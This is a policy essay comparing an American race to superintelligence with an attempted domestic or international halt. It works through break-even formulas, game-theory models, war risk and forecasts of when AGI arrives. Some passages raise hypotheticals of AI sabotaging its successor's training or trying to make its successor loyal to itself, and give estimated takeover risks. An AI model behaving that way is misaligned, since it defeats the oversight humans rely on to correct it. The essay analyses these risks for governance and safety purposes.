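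The third option would replace the quotas with a limit on which models can help with AI research. The government might allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most when AI was improving fastest, since a nine-month-old model would then be far behind the newest one. People who doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion might therefore accept the rule, because they would expect it to slow progress only a little. The rule would also delay the point at which a model has both the ability and the opportunity to sabotage its successor's training.

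The last option regulates the danger directly. Several independent groups, with the same access as employees, would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the company would have to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month. The project thinks this would be the best system if it worked well, because a company could meet the limit by using safer methods as well as by slowing down. It is also the slowest to set up and the easiest to corrupt. The assessors would rely on judgement, so a company could pressure them, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

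The claim about set-up time is plausible for the pause and weaker for everything after it. A few American companies train the leading models, and the government knows where their offices and many of their data centres are. But the AI Futures Project is describing technical preparation. It accepts that some of its proposals might need an act of Congress, and an agency that could compel audits might need one too. Its staff wrote the proposals in "the better part of a week" and don't consider them polished. Nobody has tried any of them. The project wants the government to run pilots, starting with a safety quota of 5% to 20%, so that working versions exist when somebody needs them.

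How long a domestic halt could last depends on China. The project estimates that the American lead in capability is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. A unilateral halt could therefore last up to a year before the United States lost its lead. It could go on longer if China adopted similar rules for its own reasons, and otherwise the United States could speed up again. An international agreement might allow a halt of years or even decades.

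Combining a domestic pause with negotiations would resemble what happened in 1958, when both countries had stopped testing within days of the talks opening. A one-year pause would be just long enough to negotiate an agreement as quickly as New START. The timing would be tight, since the New START negotiators already had a treaty to work from, and engineers would have to develop the checks in the same year. But premise 5 assumes that development continues at full speed during negotiations, and a government that can pause its own companies doesn't have to allow that.

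### How long mobilization would take

Supporters of a national project often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, 43 months after the full effort began in December 1941 and 35 months after the army organized its part in August 1942. An equally quick project that began in December 2026 would finish between November 2029 and July 2030.

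SALT I took 30 months to negotiate, and the Manhattan Project took about as long or longer despite having the highest wartime priority. Anyone who thinks three years is too short for a treaty like SALT I should have similar doubts about a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. However, a project can be useful before it is finished, for instance if it has made some of the laboratories more secure, whereas a treaty usually restrains nobody while it is still being negotiated.

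How long an AI project would take depends on what the government wants it to build. Data centres are quick to build. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI filled a disused factory in Memphis with 100,000 chips in 122 days, with gas turbines on site to supply some of the power. OpenAI's much larger site in Abilene, Texas, began running its first computers a little over a year after construction started in June 2024. Getting electricity takes longer. American power projects completed in 2023 typically took nearly five years from applying for a grid connection to starting to operate, according to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Data centre developers can avoid that wait by generating their own power, but by 2025 some buyers of large gas turbines also faced waits of several years. Chip factories are among the slowest things to build. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC announced its first plant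 in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there at the end of 2024.

Some of these times would fall if the government waived permits and gave AI projects top priority, as it did for the atomic bomb. It would have more trouble speeding up work inside a chip factory, where installing and tuning machines takes much of the time.

Gladstone AI's report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, is the most detailed attempt to work out what a national project would need. Jeremie and Edouard Harris wrote it after 12 months of research and interviews with more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, AI researchers and data-centre builders. They have doubts about the schedule even though they want superintelligence to be built in America and under American control.

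The Harrises are most worried about the supply chain. China makes key components of American data centres, and its government could have some of them altered for spying or sabotage. Factories in Taiwan make and package most AI chips. Moving all this to the United States could take longer than the country has, so a hurried project would have to use the existing supply chain and could install compromised parts in the buildings meant to protect the technology. The Harrises don't see this as a reason to give up, since there are ways to reduce the danger, but they warn that all of them involve hard trade-offs.

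The Harrises also argue that nobody can add security to a finished project, because protection has to be designed into the buildings and chips from the start, and nobody can redesign a chip quickly. In April 2025 they reported that many people in Silicon Valley expected AI to automate most software engineering in less than a year. If that was right, they thought, the country might need to start building a secure, gigawatt-scale data centre within months. That forecast now looks too early, at least for full automation. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project still forecast that the automated coder would arrive between 2027 and 2030. If the government had started on the supply chain when the Harrises were writing, it would have done 20 months of work by December 2026.

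Much of their evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and redactions hide parts of their argument, so readers can't check how they reached some of their conclusions. Their claims about lead times require the least trust, because public records of power stations and chip factories support them.

### Securing and directing the labs that already exist

A supporter of a national project can reply that the comparison with the Manhattan Project is unfair. In 1941 the United States had no uranium industry, and the army had to build whole towns to make the material for a bomb. The AI companies already have chips, data centres and most of the researchers. While the factories were still going up, the government could put the leading labs under contract, vet their staff and tell them what to work on. Aschenbrenner's plan is close to this. Gladstone AI agrees that the country could take some of its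 recommended steps immediately, without a full national project.

The reply is right that a government could take charge of the work quickly. It could be steering a few companies within months by signing contracts with them, and 13 months would probably be enough. But Aschenbrenner wants a government project largely to keep models from Chinese spies, and he says that kind of security takes years. *America's Superintelligence Project* estimates that many of the necessary measures would take months to years, particularly those that need new technology. The quicker measures would also slow the labs somewhat. A large share of the researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals, whom the Harrises consider vulnerable to pressure from Beijing, and a project that removed them would lose many of the people it was set up to direct.

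A hurried project would therefore tend to speed up research before it had secured the results. The Harrises think the labs are already so exposed that "there is no lead for us to lose". In one scenario they describe, an American lab comes noticeably close to superintelligence, China steals what it needs to reproduce the work and quietly sabotages the lab, and Chinese companies finish first. If that is a realistic danger, it is another reason to accept slower research in exchange for better security, as Aschenbrenner already does. The AI Futures Project suggests that this trade could even increase the United States' lead over China.

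The reply also supports the case for a halt. If Washington can take charge of the leading labs within months, it can use the same authority to make them pause, which would require less than a race because it needs no new power stations or chip factories. According to now財經, Bessent, who wants American labs to keep their advantage, has said that they could slow down at any time. An inspected treaty and a national project with its own secure supply chain would take about equally long, and a short timeline rules out both. A year or two would leave time only for a domestic pause or a race run through labs that China may already have penetrated. The pause would become more dangerous for the United States as China caught up, and the race would be dangerous for as long as the labs stayed insecure.

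## Weighing a race against an attempted halt

A domestic pause or a quick international halt looks possible within a year or two, but either could fail, and the country that tried it might by then have lost part of its lead. Racing avoids that risk but gives developers less time to learn how to control what they build. A government therefore has to judge what chance of success would justify attempting a halt.

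### The break-even chance

Suppose a future is worth 1 if people keep control of superintelligence and the rival doesn't lead, and 0 if they lose control. If the rival leads, the future loses a share h of its value. The remaining quantities are probabilities:

- s is the chance that an attempted halt succeeds.
- rR is the chance of a catastrophic loss of control in a race.
- rH is the chance of the same catastrophe after a successful halt.
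- w is the chance of leading if the country races from the start.
- w′ is the chance of leading if it first attempts a halt, fails, and then races.

People keep control in a race with a chance of 1 − rR. Even then, the rival leads with a chance of 1 − w, which costs h. The expected value of racing at once is therefore:

A = (1 − rR) × (1 − h(1 − w))

If the country attempts a halt and fails, it ends up in the same race with a different chance of leading:

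B = (1 − rR) × (1 − h(1 − w′))

After a successful halt, only the remaining risk of losing control counts:

C = 1 − rH

An attempt brings C with a chance of s and B with a chance of 1 − s, so on average it is worth sC + (1 − s)B. This is more than A when s is above the break-even chance, the lowest probability of success at which attempting a halt is better than racing:

break-even chance = (A − B) ÷ (C − B)

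The numerator is what a country loses by attempting a halt and failing instead of racing at once, and the denominator is the difference in value between a successful halt and a failed one.

This example uses h = 0.5, w = 0.8, w′ = 0.5 and rH = 0.05. These numbers are invented to show how the formula works and are not estimates.

| Risk of losing control in a race (rR) | A | B | C | Break-even chance |
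|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

On these numbers, someone who thinks a race is no more dangerous than a halt should attempt the halt only if it has at least a 60% chance of success. For someone who thinks the race carries a 40% risk, the required chance of success is below 20%.

A short timeline lowers s, the chance that a halt succeeds, because negotiators and engineers have less time. But it also leaves safety researchers less time, which may raise rR, the risk from racing, and a higher rR lowers the s needed to justify attempting a halt. The date alone therefore doesn't settle the choice, though it can matter a great deal. If so little time remained that a halt had only a 10% chance of success, attempting one would be worthwhile only if the risk from racing were at least about 58%.

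The break-even chance is also sensitive to w′, the country's chance of leading after a failed attempt, which a government can partly control. With rR at 0.2, the break-even chance falls from 0.34 to 0.15 if w′ is 70%, and rises to 0.51 if w′ is 20%. A government that negotiates while its labs keep working gives up very little, so even a slim chance of agreement justifies the talks. Aschenbrenner thinks the odds of agreement are low, but that is a better argument against stopping before negotiating than against negotiating at all.

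How bad it would be for China to lead matters less than one might expect. If a Chinese lead is as bad as losing control (h = 1), the three break-even chances become 0.60, 0.44 and 0.28. Raising h makes a failed attempt worse, but it also makes a successful halt more valuable because it prevents China from leading.

Some of the assumptions favour the halt. C is nearly 1 only if delay does no harm, but a long halt would postpone whatever medicines and wealth superintelligence could bring. The formula also has no separate term for a halt that seems to succeed while the rival cheats. Such a halt has to count as a failure, and it could leave w′ far below 0.5. Other assumptions favour the race. The formula leaves out war and the abuse of power by an American winner, and it sets the value of losing control at 0, though many people would put extinction far lower. If losing control is as far below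 0 as the best outcome is above it, the middle break-even chance falls from 0.34 to 0.24.

The formula also uses the same risk, rR, for a race that starts now and for one that starts after a failed halt. Aschenbrenner would object to this, because he thinks a country with a large lead can race more safely than one that has lost it.

### Spending a lead on safety

The AI Futures Project gives a numerical example of how a leader could give up some of its lead to make its systems safer. In this example, going from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 1.5 years at full speed and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If the government enforced the project's proposed limit on each company's risk, the chance would fall to about 40% and the United States would stay ahead of China.

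The project offers these figures "for the sake of example" and is highly uncertain about how fast the rise will be and how hard AI will be to control. The example also assumes that independent assessors can measure the risk, that the government enforces the limit, and that China can't erase the lead by stealing the models. Even the lower figure is very high. The project points out that American aviation rules allow at most one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

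With three leading companies, the project translates 40% into an average risk of roughly 1% a month for each. If the companies' risks are independent, they reach 40% in about 17 months:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) ≈ 0.40

The rise takes about that long at full speed. If the companies slowed down enough to add a year, each would have to average closer to 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%.

These figures change the comparison with a halt. Suppose a country that races now will spend its lead on safety and face a 40% risk, while a country that races after a failed halt has no lead left and faces 75%. With the other numbers as before, the break-even chance is:

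(0.54 − 0.19) ÷ (0.95 − 0.19) ≈ 0.46

If the leader would never use its lead to slow down, both races carry a 75% risk and the break-even chance is only 0.05. So the safety argument for racing is serious if the leader would slow down in time, but on these numbers it is very weak otherwise.

The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down is most valuable late in the intelligence explosion, when AI is most dangerous and also most useful for safety research. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, it could withdraw the model until it had a good fix. It could also choose designs whose reasoning people can read, even if those designs were much less efficient, or pay for more AI systems to monitor the others. Aschenbrenner also wants to keep the lead until the explosion.

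A leader can wait that long only if nobody has stolen its lead by then, so poor security is a reason to slow down earlier, while the models are less worth stealing. A government that waits may also never act. It might change its mind, or the AI might pass more dangerous milestones while people are still arguing about whether it has reached the one meant to trigger the slowdown.

Competition between American companies also makes it hard to slow down. A company that is eight months ahead of China may be only a few weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor, so it can't slow down for six months on its own without falling behind. Either the companies have to agree to slow down together, or the government has to choose to slow all of them.

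Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that it would. They object that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would treat safety as an important goal. They argue that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. A supporter of racing can reply that a later administration might care more. This reply is weaker for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, because Trump's term runs until January 2029. If superintelligence arrives before then, his administration will decide whether to use the lead for safety.

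### How competition reduces safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first superintelligence. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e (for "enmity") is how much a team minds losing.

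Take two teams that know each other's ability, and call the gap between them Δ. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. That would give it the leader's safety level minus Δ, instead of (1 − e) times the leader's safety level. The leader can therefore take precautions up to this limit, or up to 1 if the limit is higher, without making it worthwhile for the follower to overtake:

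leader's safety = Δ ÷ e

If the gap is 0.4 and enmity is total (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Doubling the gap would have the same effect. This supports premise 6, but it also means a country can make a race safer by making defeat less frightening. Aschenbrenner's promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could do that if China believed it before the race was over.

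In the model, more teams generally mean more danger, partly because the two best are likely to be closer in ability. If abilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best team and the second best is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. This favours merging the American labs, as Aschenbrenner proposes, though the merger would add a team if it persuaded another country to start its own project.

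Surprisingly, the danger of a race rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities. A follower that knows exactly how far behind it is knows how much safety to sacrifice, and a leader that knows its lead is small has reason to cut its own precautions. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to take such risks. Governments may therefore have reason to be careful about publishing precise estimates of a rival's progress. Inspectors enforcing a halt need to know whether a country has stopped, which they can sometimes find out without learning how good its models are.

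In this model nobody can agree to stop, and a disaster is no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* changes both assumptions by letting each state choose a moratorium and letting the harm from losing control exceed the benefit of winning. Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner gains everything, and uncertainty about the technology is fairly low. According to the paper's equations, a state whose rival has paused should pause too if the harm from losing control would be at least 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win. If the rival is racing, pausing alone makes sense only if the harm would be at least about 8.9 times the benefit. Between those two figures, each state wants to pause only if the other does.

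A lead makes the two states' interests diverge. Suppose one state would win 73% of the time if both behaved alike. It should join a mutual pause if the harm from losing control is at least 0.4 times the benefit of winning, but its rival should join only if the harm is at least 2.8 times the benefit. The leader has less to fear from stopping, while the follower would give up its chance to gamble on overtaking. So a country that builds a lead before offering a halt may find it easier to stop but harder to persuade its rival to do the same, unless it offers the rival something in return.

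Supporters of racing can reply that both models treat the competitors as equally careful. They think the United States would take more precautions than China would with the same lead. If so, an American lead could reduce the overall danger, because only the winner's precautions matter in these models. This holds only if the extra precautions add more safety than the United States gives up by racing, and no one has measured either amount.

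### Whether a race would start a war

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing fails on its own assumptions. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. If both are true, China has the reason Hendrycks and his co-authors describe to sabotage an American project. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres or chip factories.

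Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of such an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have much less reason to race. The project might stay secret, which they consider unlikely given the energy, buildings and staff it would need. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would have to be close, leaving no time to spare for safety.

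Better security could make a Chinese attack more likely. As long as spies can steal the American work, China can keep up and has no need to attack. If security improves enough to stop the theft, China may see force as its only option. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which relies on security to preserve the lead that would later give the US time for safety work.

Supporters of racing can answer that China would not dare to bomb a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman reply that Chinese leaders might expect a limited attack to stay limited, and might prefer that risk to permanent subordination. Rendall and colleagues also oppose racing, but they are less sure that China would attack. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over an activity that looks harmless, particularly when many politicians still regard superintelligence as science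 fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and strikes on data centres could provoke retaliation.

That doubt is reasonable for 2026, but Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The explosion is also when Aschenbrenner wants the leader to slow down and work on safety. A six-month pause then would give researchers time to test the systems, but it would also give China six more months to prevent an American victory.

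A race could also lead to war without anyone attacking an AI project. Rendall and colleagues worry that it would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI capability is harder to count than missiles, so two rivals might both enter a war expecting to win. A weaker state might even let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's partly automated "dead hand" system was meant to allow a launch if the country's leaders were killed.

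The break-even calculation can include war as another catastrophe. If a race carries a 20% chance of losing control and a 10% chance of a war that would be just as bad, the total risk is 28% and the break-even chance falls from 0.34 to 0.26. A halt could also start a war if a country enforced it by threatening to destroy data centres, and that risk would belong in rH.

### What racing does to control, and what the winner gets

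Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would be decisive only if AI improved very quickly, because otherwise rivals would have time to catch up or intervene. But rapid improvement also makes losing control more likely, since a control method that works on one system may fail on a far more capable one before anyone has found a replacement. Someone who says that winning the race would bring total dominance should therefore also accept a higher rR.

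Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that hurrying would make safety research less useful. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests that warn developers when a system has become dangerous, and these are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping.

They also set out the best reply to this argument. Researchers may need advanced models to learn how to control them, and may also use them as assistants. If so, slowing AI development also slows safety research, and a pause at today's level would produce less safety progress than its length suggests. This seems right about some technical problems but is less convincing about laws, treaties and public debate, which people can't speed up much by training a better model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum name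 five kinds of catastrophe, including preventive war, deliberate misuse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI that no one intended. Solving the technical problem of control would by itself remove only one of them, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals.

Deliberate misuse could also happen in the winning country. An AI that could defeat any foreign army would also give the people who controlled it enormous power over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman think this could destroy American democracy, particularly if a small group built the AI quickly and in secret. Supporters of racing acknowledge this risk but would rather trust a country with courts and elections than the Chinese Communist Party.

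That is a good answer to someone who prefers a Chinese victory, but the critics want neither country to win, so the relevant comparison for them is between an American victory and a halt. If an American lead is worth 0.8 instead of 1, because the winners might abuse it, the middle break-even chance falls from 0.34 to 0.17.

### If China would race anyway

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state that cares only about its survival would build superintelligence. In the example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. A Chinese superintelligence would lead to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead because the risk is lower.

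The example shows how a state could rationally accept a risk of human extinction. But the 20% can change, and if an agreement with inspections brought it below 10%, the same state would do better to hold back. Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that neither races but will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

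The choice between racing and attempting a halt depends largely on whether each side can check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy. Supporters of racing can fairly dispute this, since the companies that build the most capable models also sell AI services, often from the same data centres. If inspectors can't tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI work, two governments that would both prefer to stop may still race.

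Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by adjusting a table of payoffs. They begin with the situation as supporters of racing see it and change one number at each stage:

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | You race alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
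| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They say the order of the payoffs matters more than the particular numbers. The first two rows are both prisoner's dilemmas, so including the dangers of a race in the payoffs isn't enough to change the advice. In the third row, racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The last row is the only one in which a country does better by holding back when its rival does. Their case against racing therefore depends heavily on the claim that cooperation would be worth a great deal.

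They decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They think nobody could be certain of that, and that racing makes it more likely by convincing the rival that it has no choice. A supporter of racing can reply that certainty isn't necessary. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, the last row favours holding back only when:

5q > 3q + (1 − q), or q > 1/3

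The exact figure of one third isn't important, because the payoffs are rough. But with any payoffs in that order, a country should race if it is pessimistic enough about whether its rival will hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would make a race between the two countries look worse than their table suggests. However, a country that holds back alone still faces that danger, because its rival could lose control of its own AI.

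The disagreement is therefore partly about what China is doing. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues saw no clear public sign that the Chinese government was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people connected with the United States, including its technology industry. They also doubt that the United States has consistently acted as if it were racing, because it has repeatedly relaxed its controls on chip exports to China.

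Supporters of racing can answer that a country with a secret project wouldn't announce it, and they can point to Chinese companies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes the response of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, to the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. The institute cited a plan by Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. This is good evidence that a large Chinese company has that ambition, but weak evidence that the state has made it a national goal. The state could take over such a company's work later, as Aschenbrenner expects the American government to do with its labs.

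Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers: the United States losing the race, war, and loss of control. Supporters of racing can respond to the first by pointing out that a country that doesn't compete is more likely to fall behind. But if China isn't racing yet, an American crash programme could prompt it to start. An attempt to agree on a halt would also be more likely to succeed if China isn't racing, and the United States would lose less if the attempt failed.

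Rendall and colleagues are not confident that a ban would last, because better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They put more hope in sharing safety research with rivals. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. No country benefits if its rival loses control of superintelligence, so a government could share this research even while racing. If the research lowered the risk of a race from 40% to 20%, the break-even chance in the first example would rise from 0.18 to 0.34, and a government would have less reason to gamble on a halt.

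## What longer or more uncertain timelines would change

If AGI were further off, an attempted halt would be more likely to succeed. A race would also be less dangerous, which would make a halt less necessary. Kannegieter wrote in a Lawfare essay that even a delay in superintelligence would change the right policy.

### What ten more years would allow

If superintelligence were ten years away, governments would have time to negotiate an agreement even if the talks took almost five years, as they did for the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Engineers could build and stress-test the hardware for inspecting data centres. The United States would hold three presidential elections before the end of 2036, so a halt would not depend on one administration's view of the danger, though an early agreement would have to survive all three.

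Longer timelines would also benefit safety research. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research nonprofit Forethought, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It argues that the risk of an AI takeover would probably be lower at the later dates, because more people would have worked on the problem and other fields, such as mathematics and cybersecurity, would have advanced. The one opposing consideration it gives is that current models gain a good understanding of human values by learning from human writing, while a later AGI might come from a method less favorable to safety.

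They also expect a later intelligence explosion to be slower. AI could speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips, or helping to build more of them. Software improves fastest and AI will probably automate that work first, so an early explosion would come mostly from software. An explosion in 2045 would be more likely to depend on building chips, which takes longer. Also, if each improvement in AI is harder to make than people now expect, AGI will arrive later and progress after that will be slower.

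If Forethought is right about this, a late arrival of AGI would weaken Aschenbrenner's argument that a country could break a treaty and win before anyone responded. If the country had to build chip factories to win, other countries would have more time to notice.

However, extra time helps only if governments use it. If they wait to act until alarming systems appear, and those systems also arrive ten years later, they may gain very little.

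### How much time a freeze on computing power would buy

A freeze on the computing power that developers use for training would also appear to buy more time if AGI were further off. Suppose this computing power grows by a factor of c each year, and better algorithms multiply its effect by a factor of a. If AGI is T years away at that pace, it needs (c × a)^T times as much effective compute as developers have today. After a freeze, algorithms alone have to supply the increase:

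a^(new T) = (c × a)^T

new T = T × (ln c + ln a) ÷ ln a

With c = 5 and a = 3, a freeze would multiply the remaining time by about 2.5, so 2 years would become about 5, and 10 years would become about 25. With Aschenbrenner's trend rates, which are equal for computing power and algorithms, a freeze would exactly double the remaining time.

The extra 15 years in the second case require a freeze that lasts for 25. A freeze that lasted only five years would delay AGI by about three years in both cases:

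5 × ln 5 ÷ (ln 5 + ln 3) ≈ 3 years

This assumes that computing power resumes growing from where it stopped. If companies kept buying chips during the freeze and switched them all on afterwards, AGI that had been ten years away would still arrive in year ten, but AGI that had been two years away would arrive near the end of the freeze, still about three years late. An early freeze therefore needs to cover the production of chips as well as their use, or the delay may disappear when the freeze ends.

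The most important assumption is that algorithms keep improving at the same rate. Researchers test new algorithms on chips, so a freeze might slow this progress. If a fell from 3 to 2, a freeze would stretch the two-year case to almost eight years instead of five. But AI systems that do research could raise a. At a = 9, which means algorithms improve twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, the same AGI would be 1.4 years away without a freeze and 2.5 with one. The freeze would then delay AGI by only about a year, and the delay would be shortest during a software-driven intelligence explosion.

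The ten-year case also assumes that, without a freeze, computing power would have grown fivefold every year for a decade, an almost ten-million-fold increase that nobody could pay for. If computing power would instead have doubled each year on average, a freeze would turn ten years into 16. The formula also assumes that AGI needs a fixed amount of effective compute and that no country has hidden chips.

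### Why a later date could be worse

Some people who worry about AI risk have argued since 2023 that AGI could be safer if it comes early. American companies are ahead now, so if AGI comes soon, a Chinese company is less likely to be in the lead. A leader that doesn't fear being overtaken has less reason to rush. If the boom in language models had started ten years later, they argue, China might have been a stronger competitor from the start, and coordinating between countries is much harder than coordinating within one.

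The argument is strongest if AGI is decades away, since China's relative strength might change little over a few years. It leaves out competition between American companies, which are closer to one another than to China and would put pressure on each other whatever the date. So an early date removes some of the pressure to rush, but probably not most of it.

The writers at Forethought had expected the future to go better if AGI came later, but the point about China changed their minds. Two of them, named in the note as Mia and Will, then estimated how good the future would be for each AGI arrival date if AI did not take over. Each multiplied four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly everything, that no other catastrophe ruins civilization, that enough of those in power have good values, and that they reflect and bargain well enough to act on those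 values. A score of 1 would mean a future close to the best possible.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the United States wins the race to AGI rather than China (Will) | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Value of the future without an AI takeover (Mia) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Value of the future without an AI takeover (Will) | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

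Both give 2035 the highest value. The main drawback of 2027 is the risk that a small group seizes power during a fast intelligence explosion, and the main drawback of 2045 is China's greater influence. Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, slightly more than the figure in the note, but 2035 still has the highest value.

The estimates are guesses, and the authors think a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. The estimates also depend on the judgement, shared by supporters of racing, that Chinese dominance would be much worse than American dominance. Will estimates the risk of extreme concentration of power at 50% in China and 10% to 20% in the United States.

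Forethought uses these values to compare how much a person's effort would achieve at different dates. Reducing the chance of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may achieve the larger reduction, but doubts that funders could, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by the end of 2027. For work on problems other than takeover, such as preventing coups, it tentatively favours the latest date, because civilization is more likely to survive long enough to benefit.

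A later AGI could be worse for the United States without making racing the better choice. Suppose China has caught up, so that the United States has a 50% chance of leading if it races at once and a 30% chance if it races after a failed halt. With a 20% risk of losing control and the other numbers from the break-even example, racing is worth 0.60, while attempting a halt with a 50% chance of success is worth about 0.74. China's progress lowers the value of both options, but it lowers the value of racing more.

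The spread of computing power is a harder problem for supporters of a halt. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a system that needs a million chips in 2027 would need only about 17 of the same chips in 2037. Ten years may be too far to extrapolate, but even if progress were much slower, inspectors who look for large data centres would eventually miss such systems. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shares the worry of Rendall and colleagues that a pause might last only until people can build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

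Bostrom also warns that if a pause came too early, people might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when they needed to. Failed warnings could have a similar effect. If forecasters who predicted AGI in 2027 turn out to be wrong, officials may pay less attention to them in 2035, when they might be right.

### Doubt about AGI and the race for adoption

In 2025 some prominent people in American AI policy became more doubtful about early AGI. Few of them concluded that there was now time to negotiate a halt. Most wanted the United States to compete on something else, such as how widely people use AI or how much of it American companies sell.

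Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn made the fullest case for this in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), published soon after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people who expected a breakthrough. They thought superintelligence was unlikely to be imminent, and argued that researchers couldn't agree on what AGI was, so nobody knew what would count as reaching it. They wanted Washington to treat competition with China as "a marathon, not a sprint".

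Horowitz and Kahn argue mainly from history. A German engineer, Nicolaus Otto, invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but German companies did not capture all the gains. The most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company that succeeded through better production methods. Horowitz and Kahn expect AI to follow the same pattern, and they worry that China is ahead in using robots and has a national plan for widespread adoption by 2027. They don't propose a pause, but recommend AI training for public employees, billions of dollars in government purchases, and more computing power for university researchers.

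Some of their evidence is out of date. They described the best models' reasoning as shallow, which is hard to maintain after the mathematical results of 2026. The historical argument holds up better, because offices and factories have to adopt even a very capable model before it changes an economy. But that argument is about economic gains and does not rule out the sudden military advantage that Aschenbrenner fears.

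Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, also changed his views in 2025. Later that year, he and Selina Xu argued in the New York Times that Americans should stop obsessing over AGI, according to the newsletter post *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. Asia Times has raised a related worry about China, that the United States could produce the most advanced models and still fall behind in using them across its economy.

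The Trump administration reached a similar position. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong, because the leading models were bunching together instead of one pulling away. He judged the race by the global market share of American chips and models. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, is titled "Winning the Race", yet Horowitz and Kahn note that it may avoid mentioning AGI. National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes a government that was publicly committed to winning an economic and technological race and had removed its predecessor's rules to go faster. In May 2025 the administration cancelled limits on chip exports two days before they were due to take effect.

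Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a different position from these writers, with whom they are often grouped. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they see no straightforward reason for countries to race by neglecting safety, because most of the accidents from careless adoption happen at home. They compare this with nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, never produced an arms race. They leave military AI out of the comparison, though it matters most to Aschenbrenner.

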